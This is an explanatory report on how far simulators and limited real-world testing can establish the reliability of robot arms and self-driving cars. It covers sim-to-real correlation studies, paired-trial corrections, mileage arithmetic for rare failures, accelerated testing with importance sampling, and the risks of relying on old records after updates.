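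If the team knew about the factor of ten, it could multiply X's rates by ten. This correction would work only for controllers with the same factor, and a new controller that exploits the simulator will not have it.

Real and simulated robots can also have similar success rates while behaving differently. In *X2Real* (2026), a robot arm put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but did it in different ways. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the paths that the real and simulated robots take, and sorting failures by type, such as a missed grasp, a dropped object or a misunderstood instruction. The paper does not test these measures.

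### The robots that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues first tested their nine controllers under the settings of a 2019 public competition held in Habitat. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. Almost every controller had a success rate near 100% in the simulator, but real success rates varied widely. The team also measured efficiency by dividing the length of the shortest possible path by the length of the path taken, with failed runs scoring zero. The correlation for this score was 0.60, and the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs of controllers in the wrong order.

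Much of the disagreement between simulated and real results came from how Habitat handled collisions. When the simulated robot hit a wall at an angle, Habitat let it slide along the surface, as many video games do, whereas the real robot stopped on contact. Some controllers had learned to steer into obstacles and slide around them. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line between its start and end points, so a slide around a corner could count as a shortcut through the wall.

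The team then searched for better simulator settings, using the same controllers and real runs as before. It tried Habitat with sliding on and off, and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements, and kept the combination with the highest correlation, which was no sliding and no movement error. The correlation rose to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for efficiency, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell to five. By the paper's figures, the average absolute error in the efficiency score fell from 0.14 to 0.05.

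The new correlations are probably too high, for the same reason that the best of many controllers looks too good. Kadian and colleagues chose among 22 settings using the same real runs they then used to report the correlations, and they did not check the choice with new controllers or in another real room. Turning off sliding is physically justified because real robots do not slide, but removing all movement error is not, because real motors are imprecise. The team suspected that its model of this imprecision was wrong. The correlations are also based on only nine controllers. If these were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.84 would run from about 0.4 to 0.97.

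### Robot arms in physics simulators

Most recent studies test robot arms whose controllers take camera images and a written instruction as input. Developers often train these controllers on recordings of real robots and use the simulator only for testing. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated test scenes, and concluded that such tests can reliably substitute for real ones if builders reduce the differences between the simulated and real setups in appearance and in how the arm responds to commands.

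In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) built a more detailed simulator for one widely used robot arm. They fitted 14 parameters for friction and inertia in the arm's joints to three recorded movements, then ran nearly 800 paired real and simulated trials with three controllers, seven tasks and five kinds of change to the scene. Each run earned partial credit for the stages it completed. Putting an object into a container, for example, had five equally weighted stages: reaching the object, grasping it, lifting it, bringing it close to the container and getting it inside. Real and simulated scores were strongly correlated and close to equal. Partial credit gives more information from a small number of trials, but a robot that always drops the object at the last moment still scores 80% on this task.

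*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with the same real robot. It tested five controllers on nine tasks under four kinds of change, using 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The table gives the correlation between simulated and real success rates for each.

| Simulator | Lighting and image quality | Positions of objects | Wording of the instruction | Unfamiliar objects | Average |
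|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.09 | Not tested | 0.40 |

SIMPLER's average correlation of 0.40 is far too low to make it the reliable substitute for real-world testing that *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* described, at least for these newer controllers and tasks. REALM did best, but it had an advantage because Sedlacek and colleagues had fitted it to the type of robot used in the real runs. Each correlation is based on only five controllers, so the difference between 0.79 and 0.73 means little.

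The simulators were better at identifying the best controller than these averages suggest. REALM and VLA-Arena both ranked the same controller first under all four kinds of change, and it was the best in the real world under three of them. SIMPLER's top-ranked controller was the best in the real world under two of its three kinds of change.

There were larger differences in what made controllers fail. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance the most, and changes in lighting and image quality hurt it the least. REALM reproduced that pattern. In VLA-Arena, moving the objects hurt performance far more than replacing them, so a team relying on it might have worked on the wrong weakness.

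*A Practical Recipe* also found that light training on simulated examples before the test raised REALM's average correlation from 0.79 to 0.88. A controller trained only on real images may do badly in a simulator just because the images look different, and a little training on simulated ones removes that problem. Too much teaches the controller fixed movements and hides how well it copes with change. The extra training also produces a different controller, so the team has to run the retrained version on the real robot as well. Otherwise, the simulated and real trials would test different controllers.

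Other studies report higher correlations, but a correlation is hard to interpret without knowing what each point represents. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 for four controllers on three tasks at several levels of difficulty. A simulator can score well on such a test by predicting which tasks are hard, even if it ranks the controllers poorly. In *X2Real*, all the points come from one controller on different tasks, so the result shows only how well the simulator predicts task difficulty. The correlation was 0.96 on general handling tasks and 0.74 when the test included all tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, using 752 real trials from a network of laboratories. It compared overall results without rebuilding each real scene, so it cannot show whether the simulator predicts any single attempt.

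### Learned world models as evaluators

Building a physics simulator that matches a real scene can take months. A learned world model can instead start from a photograph of the scene and generate video of what the robot's cameras would see as it moves. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, tested this with a version of the company's video generator retrained on robot recordings. The study compared eight versions of a controller for a two-armed robot on five tasks and included more than 1,600 real trials. Each simulated run began with images from the robot's four cameras and lasted eight seconds. People then judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded.

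The world model ranked the eight versions accurately, but it predicted lower success rates than they achieved in reality. The world model that Xu and colleagues tested made the opposite error and rated many failures as successes. A team therefore cannot assume that a world model will err in a particular direction, and has to measure the error with real trials.

The DeepMind team also used an image editor to add things to the scenes, such as a coloured cloth, soft toys or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and then set up the same scenes in reality. For the best controller, the world model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce performance the most, followed by a new background, and that the toys would reduce it the least. Ranking the controllers on unfamiliar objects was harder because they all did badly, so there was little difference between them to predict, as with the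 near-perfect scores in Habitat.

Edited scenes are especially useful for testing dangerous situations. In one generated video, a robot told to grab a red block touched a person's hand on the way. In another, a robot told to close a laptop shut it on a pair of scissors. The team recreated both situations with props, and the real robot did the same. These trials show that the world model can find real hazards, but they don't measure how many it misses or how many of the hazards it predicts are not real. The model also sometimes made objects appear from nowhere, mostly when the gripper was touching something small.

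Researchers disagree about whether world models or physics simulators make better tests. *WorldEval* (2025) compared its own world model with a physics simulator of the same robot, whose appearance was corrected using SIMPLER's methods. The physics simulator predicted real results poorly, even when the tasks and objects matched. Sedlacek and colleagues object that a world model does not let testers set an object's mass or the lighting precisely, and does not guarantee accurate physics. *WorldEval* tested only one physics simulator, and REALM's closer agreement with reality suggests that a better-fitted one might have done well. World models are easier to extend to new scenes, while physics simulators suit tests that change one condition at a time.

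### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

Paired trials can do more than grade a simulator. They can also correct it. Suppose a robot fails 4% of 10,000 simulated tasks. The team then picks another 200 tasks at random and runs each one in both places. The robot fails 11% of these in reality and 5% in the simulator, so the simulator is 6 points too low on average. The corrected estimate is 4 + 6, or 10%. In general,

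estimate = average of S over the simulated runs + average of (Y − S) over the pairs

where S and Y are the simulated and real results of a single task, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. On average the estimate is right however bad the simulator is, provided that all the tasks come at random from the same population.

A good simulator makes the estimate more precise. Suppose that, of the 200 pairs, 9 failed in both places, 13 only in reality and 1 only in the simulator. The real runs alone would give a failure rate of 11% with a standard error of 2.2 points, while the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.8 points. Matching that precision with real runs alone would take about 290 tasks.

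The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between Y and S across tasks. The team can multiply the simulated results by a weight λ in both parts of the estimate. With so many simulated runs that their own random error is negligible, the variance from n pairs is

(σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_S + λ²σ_S²) / n

where σ_Y and σ_S are the standard deviations of the real and simulated results. The best weight is λ = ρσ_Y/σ_S, which reduces the variance to σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n. Real runs alone have a variance of σ_Y²/n, so the simulator saves a share ρ² of the real trials. The table compares this with the unweighted estimate, for σ_Y = σ_S.

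| Correlation across tasks | Real trials saved, best weight | Real trials saved, no weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | None |
| 0.3 | 9% | Needs 40% more |

This ρ is measured across one controller's individual tasks, so it can be far lower than the correlations between controllers' averages in the studies above. If a controller fails a random half of its tasks in reality and an independently chosen half in the simulator, the two averages are equal, but ρ is zero and the simulator saves nothing.

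Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied this correction to a robot arm picking up toy kitchen items. Their method, SureSim, uses the unweighted estimate and puts a confidence interval around it that is valid for any number of trials. They had about 120 real objects, made a 3D model of each from a photograph, and took extra simulated objects from a public collection.

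One controller had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested it on all the other objects. With 60 paired objects, ρ averaged 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For π₀, a general-purpose controller, ρ was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When the team left out the hardest of π₀'s four starting positions, ρ fell to −0.05 and the simulator no longer reduced the number of real trials needed. The controller did well from the other three positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences in its results.

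The formula gives savings of 52% and 35% for correlations of 0.72 and 0.59. SureSim saved less, partly because it does not weight the simulated results and partly because an interval that holds for small samples has to be wider. Badithela and colleagues also tried a rival method that estimates the best weight from the data. They used two versions of a simulator and treated one as reality so that they could check the answers. The rival method's intervals missed the true average more often as the number of simulated runs grew.

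Some of the correlation came from careful pairing. A real robot can succeed once and fail once from what looks like the same starting position, so a single simulated run is a poor prediction. Badithela and colleagues ran 20 simulations for each real starting position, shifting the object slightly within a 2 cm square, and averaged the results. They also used the same random seed in simulation and on the real robot. The guarantee strictly requires a single random sample, an assumption that held only roughly because the extra simulated objects came from a different collection from the real ones. To reduce the mismatch, the researchers removed simulated objects unlike any in the real set.

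The method works best for failures common enough to appear among the pairs. If a car fails once in a million kilometres, a few hundred paired drives will almost certainly contain no real failure, so the team can't estimate the correction or ρ.

### When a validation expires

Paired trials are evidence about the controllers, tasks and conditions they included. If a team had tested Habitat only with controllers that kept well away from walls, the simulated and real results might have agreed closely, and the team would have had no warning about the first controller that learned to slide. Further training makes such a surprise more likely.

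The correction may also stop working when the controller changes. The 6 points in the example above apply to one controller. If a new version fails 2% of the simulated tasks, adding the same 6 points gives a real failure rate of 8%. This assumes that the update reduced real and simulated failures by the same number of percentage points. If the update only taught the robot to exploit the simulator, the real rate is still 10%.

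Before relying on old pairs, a team can compare the situations and actions in the new controller's simulated runs with those in the paired trials. The old pairs are still useful where the two overlap. The team needs new pairs for situations and actions the old trials did not cover, such as driving faster or passing closer to obstacles, and after a change to the robot, its surroundings or the simulator.

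### Errors that more data cannot remove

Normal operation continually produces real data, but only about what the current controller does. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, study this problem for an operator who fits a simulator to past records and then follows its recommendations. Their example is a shop that orders stock this way. If it sells out, it doesn't learn whether customers would have bought more. Similarly, a fleet of cars that always wait for five-second gaps in traffic produces no data about four-second gaps. If other drivers become less willing to slow down, four-second gaps become more dangerous, but the fleet's records don't show it.

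Parikh and colleagues prove that no analysis of the collected data can reliably detect a change that affects only situations and actions no machine has tried. Refitting the simulator to the latest data does not help, because those data do not cover what changed. If the change continues, the loss compared with the best fixed policy grows with the square of the operating time.

To detect such a change, the operator has to deliberately try other actions, which makes performance worse if those actions are inferior. Parikh and colleagues compare doing this across the whole fleet for as long as it operates with running a randomised experiment on a few machines for a fixed period. They favour the experiment when mistakes have serious consequences and the world may not have changed at all. For a car, that could mean testing four-second gaps on a closed track with dummy vehicles. Even an experiment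 can only test situations that some machine reaches.

An earlier version of the paper, *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (2026), claimed more broadly that a simulator's error has two parts. One part, which randomised trials can identify, comes from differences between the conditions in which engineers calibrated the simulator and those in which they use it. The other is a "parametric residual" that no further interaction with the real world can reduce.

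The car whose brakes took 0.3 seconds to engage shows how such a residual can arise. Its simulator had no setting for that delay, so the fitted friction was too low, and a thousand more stops from the same speed would give the same wrong value. Stops from a lower speed would reveal the error, but refitting friction to the extra data wouldn't fix it, because no single value fits both speeds.

The claim applies to a simulator whose equations stay the same. If engineers work out that the brakes respond slowly, they can add the delay to the equations and refit the friction. Until then, they can use paired trials to correct the average result without knowing the cause, but the simulator will still mispredict individual stops.

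## Working out how much real operation a claim needs

Paired trials help little when failures are too rare to appear in them. To check a very low failure rate, a team has to operate the machine for a long time, and the team can estimate in advance how long.

### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has a probability p of failing in each of n independent runs. The chance that every run succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

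(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per kilometre, the same reasoning starts from e^(−λd) = 0.05 and gives λ ≈ 3/d after d failure-free kilometres, which is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives an upper limit of 10% and the exact calculation gives 9.5%.

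Gigaflow's simulated rate was about one incident per 3 million km. Setting 3/d equal to that rate gives d = 9 million km, which must be driven without a collision or a departure from the road. Gigaflow simulates that distance in 75 minutes, while a hundred real cars averaging 40 km/h around the clock would take about three months to drive it.

The calculation assumes that the software stays the same, that the roads and weather match those in the claim, and that the kilometres are independent. A hundred cars driving in one city during the same dry month provide less evidence than the same number of independent kilometres would. The team also has to count the same types of incidents on the road as it did in the simulator, including scrapes that nobody would report to the police.

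A controller can be better than claimed and still be unlikely to complete 9 million km without an incident. One that exactly meets the claim of one incident per 3 million km has a 5% chance, and one that is twice as good has a 22% chance. For an 80% chance of passing, the controller must average about 40 million km between incidents, which is 13 times better than the claim.

A test that allows some failures is fairer to a good controller, but it takes longer.

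| Incidents allowed | Upper limit on the rate after d km | Distance needed to show at most one per 3 million km |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/d | 9.0 million km |
| 1 | 4.74/d | 14.2 million km |
| 2 | 6.30/d | 18.9 million km |
| 3 | 7.75/d | 23.3 million km |
| 5 | 10.51/d | 31.5 million km |

The team has to choose a row before the test begins. Suppose it plans for no incidents, has one, and then extends the test to 14.2 million km in the hope of having no more. A controller right at the limit then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it more.

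### The distance needed to match human drivers

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, did this arithmetic for self-driving cars at RAND, an American research organisation. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A car therefore has to drive

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. That is about 440 million km, and 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years.

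Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate to within 20%, and how far to show that it was 20% lower than the human rate. For the second calculation, they required an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it was real.

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
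| Show that the rate is no higher, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The middle row is calculated from the margin of error on a count of failures. A count of x failures has a standard error of about √x, so its 95% margin of error is 1.96/√x of the count. Setting that to 0.2 gives x = 96. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths. A safer car would need to drive even farther for the same precision, because deaths would occur less often.

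A larger fleet would cover the required miles sooner. Ten thousand cars would drive 275 million miles in 46 days, though they would still need five years to drive 11 billion miles. But a company would then have 10,000 cars on public roads before anyone knew whether they were as safe as human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock consider their figures optimistic. Developers will change the software during a test that lasts years, and the human rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars began to protect people better in crashes. People also fail to report many injuries and crashes, so the human rates in the last two columns are probably too low.

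### Why showing an improvement takes longer

Suppose version A of a controller fails once per million km and version B once per 2 million km. The team might want to show that B meets a fixed limit of one failure per million km, or that B is better than A.

Completing 3 million km without a failure would be enough to show that B meets the limit, but B has only a 22% chance of doing so. B has about an 82% chance of passing a longer test that allows up to 12 failures in 19.4 million km. Both tests have a 5% risk of passing a controller whose failure rate is right at the limit.

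To show that B is better than A, the team also has to measure A, whose failures are random too. Let both versions drive the same distance. If they are equally reliable, each failure is as likely to come from B as from A, so B's expected share is p₀ = 1/2. If B fails half as often, its expected share is p₁ = 1/3. The total number of failures needed to distinguish these two cases, with a 5% one-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, is approximately

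N = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

= [(0.822 + 0.397) / 0.167]² ≈ 54

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. Together, the two versions fail 1.5 times for every million km that each drives, so 54 failures take 54/1.5, or 36 million km for each version. The team would conclude that B is better if B had 20 or fewer of the 54 failures. (Because failures come in whole numbers, the exact chance of detecting the improvement is nearer 77%.)

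Comparing the versions therefore takes 72 million km of driving, nearly four times as much as testing B against a fixed limit. Gigaflow simulates 36 million km in five hours. The fleet of 100 cars would need about a year for each version, and the developers might have replaced both by then.

Large improvements are easier to detect. The next table again assumes that A fails once per million km.

| B's true failure rate | Failures needed in all | Distance for each version |
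|---|---|---|
| 20% below A's | 499 | 277 million km |
| Half of A's | 54 | 36 million km |
| A tenth of A's | 8 | 7 million km |
| A hundredth of A's | 5 | 5 million km |

For the hundredfold gain in the last row, if all five failures come from A, the team can conclude that B is better, since equally reliable versions would produce that result only 3% of the time. But the result shows with 95% confidence only that B's failure rate is at least 18% lower than A's. To show that B fails no more than once per 100 million km, the team needs 300 million km without a failure.

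The rule of three can't be used as a shortcut for comparing A with B. If A has driven 3 million km and B 30 million, both without a failure, B's upper limit on the failure rate is ten times lower only because B drove further. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against comparing such limits, because each is deliberately pessimistic and combining them compounds the pessimism. A long record for A from ordinary service does help, as long as A drove in the same conditions as B. How much of A's record can count towards B's is a separate problem that arises with every update.

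### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

The distances above are for cars, and aircraft have to meet much stricter limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and a good estimate would need far more than one.

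Butler and Finelli of NASA also considered whether engineers could predict high reliability from how quickly a program improves during debugging. They used data from a program whose probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard. The last would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

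Running tests faster than real time did not help enough either. For a slow system that receives one input a minute and must fail less than once in a billion hours, testing at 1,000 times normal speed would still take 42 years to find the last bug.

Simulators are now much faster than that. At 42 years of driving per hour, Gigaflow would simulate 1.14 million years in a little over three years. But engineers would still need to know that the simulator is accurate about events that happen once in 10 billion hours, and they have no recordings of such events to compare it with.

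Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a clean test. Suppose someone starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees the system run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

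Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. An observer has to see it run for a billion hours without a failure to believe that it has an even chance of lasting another billion.

Someone who already has good reasons to trust the system can start from a stronger belief. The general formula is

[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

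where a and b describe what the observer believed before the test. With a = 1, the observer begins by giving the system an even chance of lasting b hours, and after the test that figure becomes b + t₀. If b is a million hours, 1,000 hours of testing raise it to 1,001,000. Nearly all of the confidence was there before the test.

The case for very high reliability therefore has to rest mainly on other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini looked at several kinds, including mathematical proofs, independently written backup programs and the developer's past successes. They found that each helps, but not enough. For example, if a development method has produced ten reliable enough systems in ten attempts, the same kind of reasoning gives the eleventh a one-in-twelve chance of falling short.

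In other fields, engineers build trust by keeping designs simple and changing them in small steps. A large neural network retrained from scratch offers neither reassurance. The difficulty is well known in industry, and according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

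Very reliable systems can still exist. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime per year until a large outage in January 1990. People knew this because a great many switches had been in use for years.

### Counting minor crashes and near-misses

A test can be shorter if it counts something more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND study on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes. He pointed out that seat belts and airbags prevent deaths in many crashes, and that self-driving cars will still have them. From RAND's graph, he estimated that the test would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. RAND's table gives 1.6 million miles, still far fewer than the 275 million needed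 when counting deaths.

This works only if the new driver's crashes are about as deadly as the old one's:

deaths per mile = crashes per mile × deaths per crash

At the rates Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for each death. Suppose a controller crashes half as often but has one death for every 60 crashes. It would have 95 crashes and 1.58 deaths per 100 million miles. Its death rate would be 45% higher than that of human drivers, although it would look twice as safe if judged only by its crash rate.

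Deaths per crash can differ a lot between controllers, even ones trained in the same simulator on the same roads. For example, using a little human driving data made collisions by Cornelisse and colleagues' controllers much less violent. A controller's crashes can also differ in kind from a person's. It may avoid the low-speed bumps that make up much of people's crashes but still drive at full speed into an object it has misclassified.

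Recording the speed and type of each crash reduces the problem, because the team can then estimate the risk of death separately for each kind of crash. This is much safer than assuming a single ratio for all crashes, because speed and direction of impact affect people's bodies in the same way whoever is driving.

Near-misses are more common still, but using them to estimate the crash rate requires a further assumption, that the ratio of crashes to near-misses stays constant. A controller with fast reactions can have many near-misses and few crashes, because it can pass close to other cars without hitting them. A controller that fails to see pedestrians in dark clothing may have few near-misses of the usual kind, because it never brakes hard or swerves for them. If developers also penalise near-misses in training, the number of near-misses can fall while the crash rate stays the same.

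Disengagements, in which a person takes over from the automated system, are another substitute. The introduction to *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares 20 disengagements per million miles for the best automated cars with 1.9 crashes per million miles for human drivers, as evidence that the cars were still much less safe. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that critics consider the disengagement rate biased. The comparison also assumes that a disengagement is about as serious as a crash, although a careful safety driver may take over many times when no crash would have followed.

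### Accelerated testing

Engineers can also test crash-causing situations more often than they would normally occur. They begin by searching for failures. Feng and colleagues trained a network to control the eight cars nearest to a simulated self-driving car, with a reward of 20 whenever that car crashed. In one of the crashes it found, three cars boxed the self-driving car in. One cut in from ahead on the right, another moved over from behind on the left, and the third sped up from behind on the right.

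Such a search gives developers faults to fix, but not a failure rate, because real traffic might produce that combination once a week or once a century. Importance sampling provides the rate. It makes dangerous events more common in the test and then gives each crash less weight to compensate:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) Σ Cᵢ P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of test drives, and Cᵢ is 1 if drive i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that drive's events in ordinary traffic, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the test.

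Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close on one trip in 10,000, and the controller crashes on a tenth of those trips and no others. The true crash rate is then one per 100,000 trips. Estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, or 10 million ordinary trips.

Now let a car cut in on half of all test trips. In 2,000 trips there are about 1,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 1/5,000, so the estimate is

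100 × (1/5,000) / 2,000 = 1/100,000

The answer and the precision are the same as before, from a five-thousandth of the trips.

The method is less reliable when the engineers don't know all the ways in which the controller can crash. Suppose that on one trip in 100,000 a mattress falls off a lorry ahead, and the controller always hits it. This doubles the true crash rate to two per 100,000. If the test makes cut-ins more common but not falling mattresses, there is a 98% chance that no mattress falls in 2,000 trips. The estimate then stays near one per 100,000, and its narrow margin of error doesn't account for the missing half of the crashes. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a common remedy, which is to find the most likely version of each type of dangerous event and draw test cases around all of them, but this helps only with types that someone has found.

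### Dense reinforcement learning

Tests of long drives in heavy traffic are harder to accelerate than tests of a single cut-in. As in Dejavu, the weight for a whole drive is the product of the ratios for every action along the way, and it can vary so much that a few drives dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, reduced this problem by having the other cars behave as recorded human drivers do, except when a network occasionally made the most threatening car do something dangerous. At all other moments the ratio was 1, which left the weight unchanged.

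Ordinary reinforcement learning could not train such a network, and made no progress in the search for failures, because almost nothing that happens in traffic affects whether there will be a crash. Feng and colleagues' method, dense reinforcement learning, discards every moment at which a crash is not possible within about a second and joins up the rest. This removed 99.3% of the time steps in the search for failures. Gigaflow's filter for uninformative samples, described earlier, uses a similar idea.

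They trained the test traffic by penalising each crash in proportion to its weights. This pushes the network to make the most likely kinds of crash common in the test, so that no single crash counts for too much.

They checked the method against ordinary simulator testing on 400-metre stretches of two-lane motorway. The self-driving car crashed once in about 6.3 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic and once in about 310 in the test traffic. After weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed, as did the types of crash and the speeds at impact. Measuring the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives in ordinary traffic but an average of 91,000 in the test traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. At a busy German roundabout, the method reduced the number of drives needed by a factor of about 2,400.

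The team then tested a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving program Autoware, on two test tracks in Michigan. The other vehicles existed only in a simulator, which synchronized their movements with the real car's. The crash-rate estimate reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. Feng and colleagues estimated that ordinary testing would have needed 25 million and 21 million drives, more than 100,000 times as many. Nobody could make that many drives on a track, so this comparison, unlike the simulated one, was not checked against a long ordinary test.

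A margin of 30% is also too wide to show that a new version is 20% better than the last, though it is narrow enough to tell whether a car crashes ten times as often as human drivers do.

Later researchers have built on the method. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to generate adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the approach as evidence that learning methods can actively expose failures, and proposes guiding the training of driving controllers with a map of the risk around a car.

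### Where the probabilities come from

Feng and colleagues describe their estimates as unbiased, meaning that the accelerated test gives the same result, on average, as ordinary testing in their simulated traffic. That traffic came from recordings of human drivers. The accelerated test cannot show whether the simulated traffic produces dangerous behaviour as often as real traffic does, because P in the formula is the probability in the simulator.

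In the cut-in example, suppose cars cut in dangerously on one trip in 2,500 instead of one in 10,000. The true crash rate is then one per 25,000 trips, but every weight is four times too small, so the test still gives one per 100,000. More test trips would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong answer. Anything the simulator never produces has a probability of zero, and no choice of q can bring it into the test. Feng and colleagues varied the traffic and the shape of the road but not, for example, the weather.

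The problem is worse in a simulator whose designers chose the probabilities. Gigaflow's shares of inattentive and erratic drivers make training harder, as intended, but they aren't measurements of how people drive. A crash rate estimated in that traffic with importance sampling would depend directly on those shares.

Real data can correct the probabilities with much less driving than a full test of the controller would need. The crash rate in the example is the frequency of dangerous cut-ins multiplied by the chance of crashing in one, and a team can measure these separately. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating the frequency to within 20% takes 96 cut-ins, or about 960,000 recorded trips. Human drivers can make those trips in ordinary cars with cameras, and the recordings remain useful when the controller changes. To measure the chance of crashing, the team can stage cut-ins on a closed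 track with dummy vehicles. If the true chance is 10%, the team can estimate it to within about 3.4 percentage points from 300 staged cut-ins.

Dividing the work this way assumes that other drivers treat the controller as they treat the drivers in the recordings. If the controller is cautious and leaves large gaps, they may cut in front of it more often than they would a human driver. The team can check this only by testing the controller on the road, but measuring how often people cut in takes far less driving than measuring how often the controller crashes.

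## Checking again after each update

Evidence from real operation is about the version of the controller that produced it. Suppose version A has driven 9 million km without an incident, enough to support a claim of at most one incident per 3 million km. The developers then retrain it to handle roadworks better, producing version B, which has not yet driven on real roads. If the team ignores A's record, B needs 9 million incident-free km of its own to support the same claim, and version C may be ready before B has finished. If the team counts A's record as evidence for B, it assumes that the retraining did no harm.

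With ordinary software, engineers can often check this assumption by listing the changed lines and tracing which functions use them. But retraining can change every parameter in a neural network, and the parameters that steer the car through roadworks also help steer it everywhere else. Retraining the car to handle roadworks better may therefore make it worse at passing cyclists. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes using data from earlier versions to support a reliability claim for a learned component as probably infeasible, because such components are so hard to explain.

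Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that, for all software, the safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. They object that this discards useful evidence, since small changes rarely cause a large loss of reliability. It is difficult, though, to decide how much of the old record still counts after a change.

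### How a better average can hide new failures

A regression is a failure at something the previous version did correctly. An update can cause regressions and still lower the overall failure rate, as in this example.

| | Share of driving | A's failures per million km | B's failures per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 90% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| City streets after dark | 10% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| All driving | 100% | 1.1 | 0.86 |

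B fails 22% less often than A overall, but two and a half times as often in the city after dark. If the operator responds to the better average by expanding its night service until city streets after dark make up 30% of the driving, B's overall failure rate rises to 1.78, compared with 1.3 for A. B is safer than A only while those streets account for less than a sixth of the driving.

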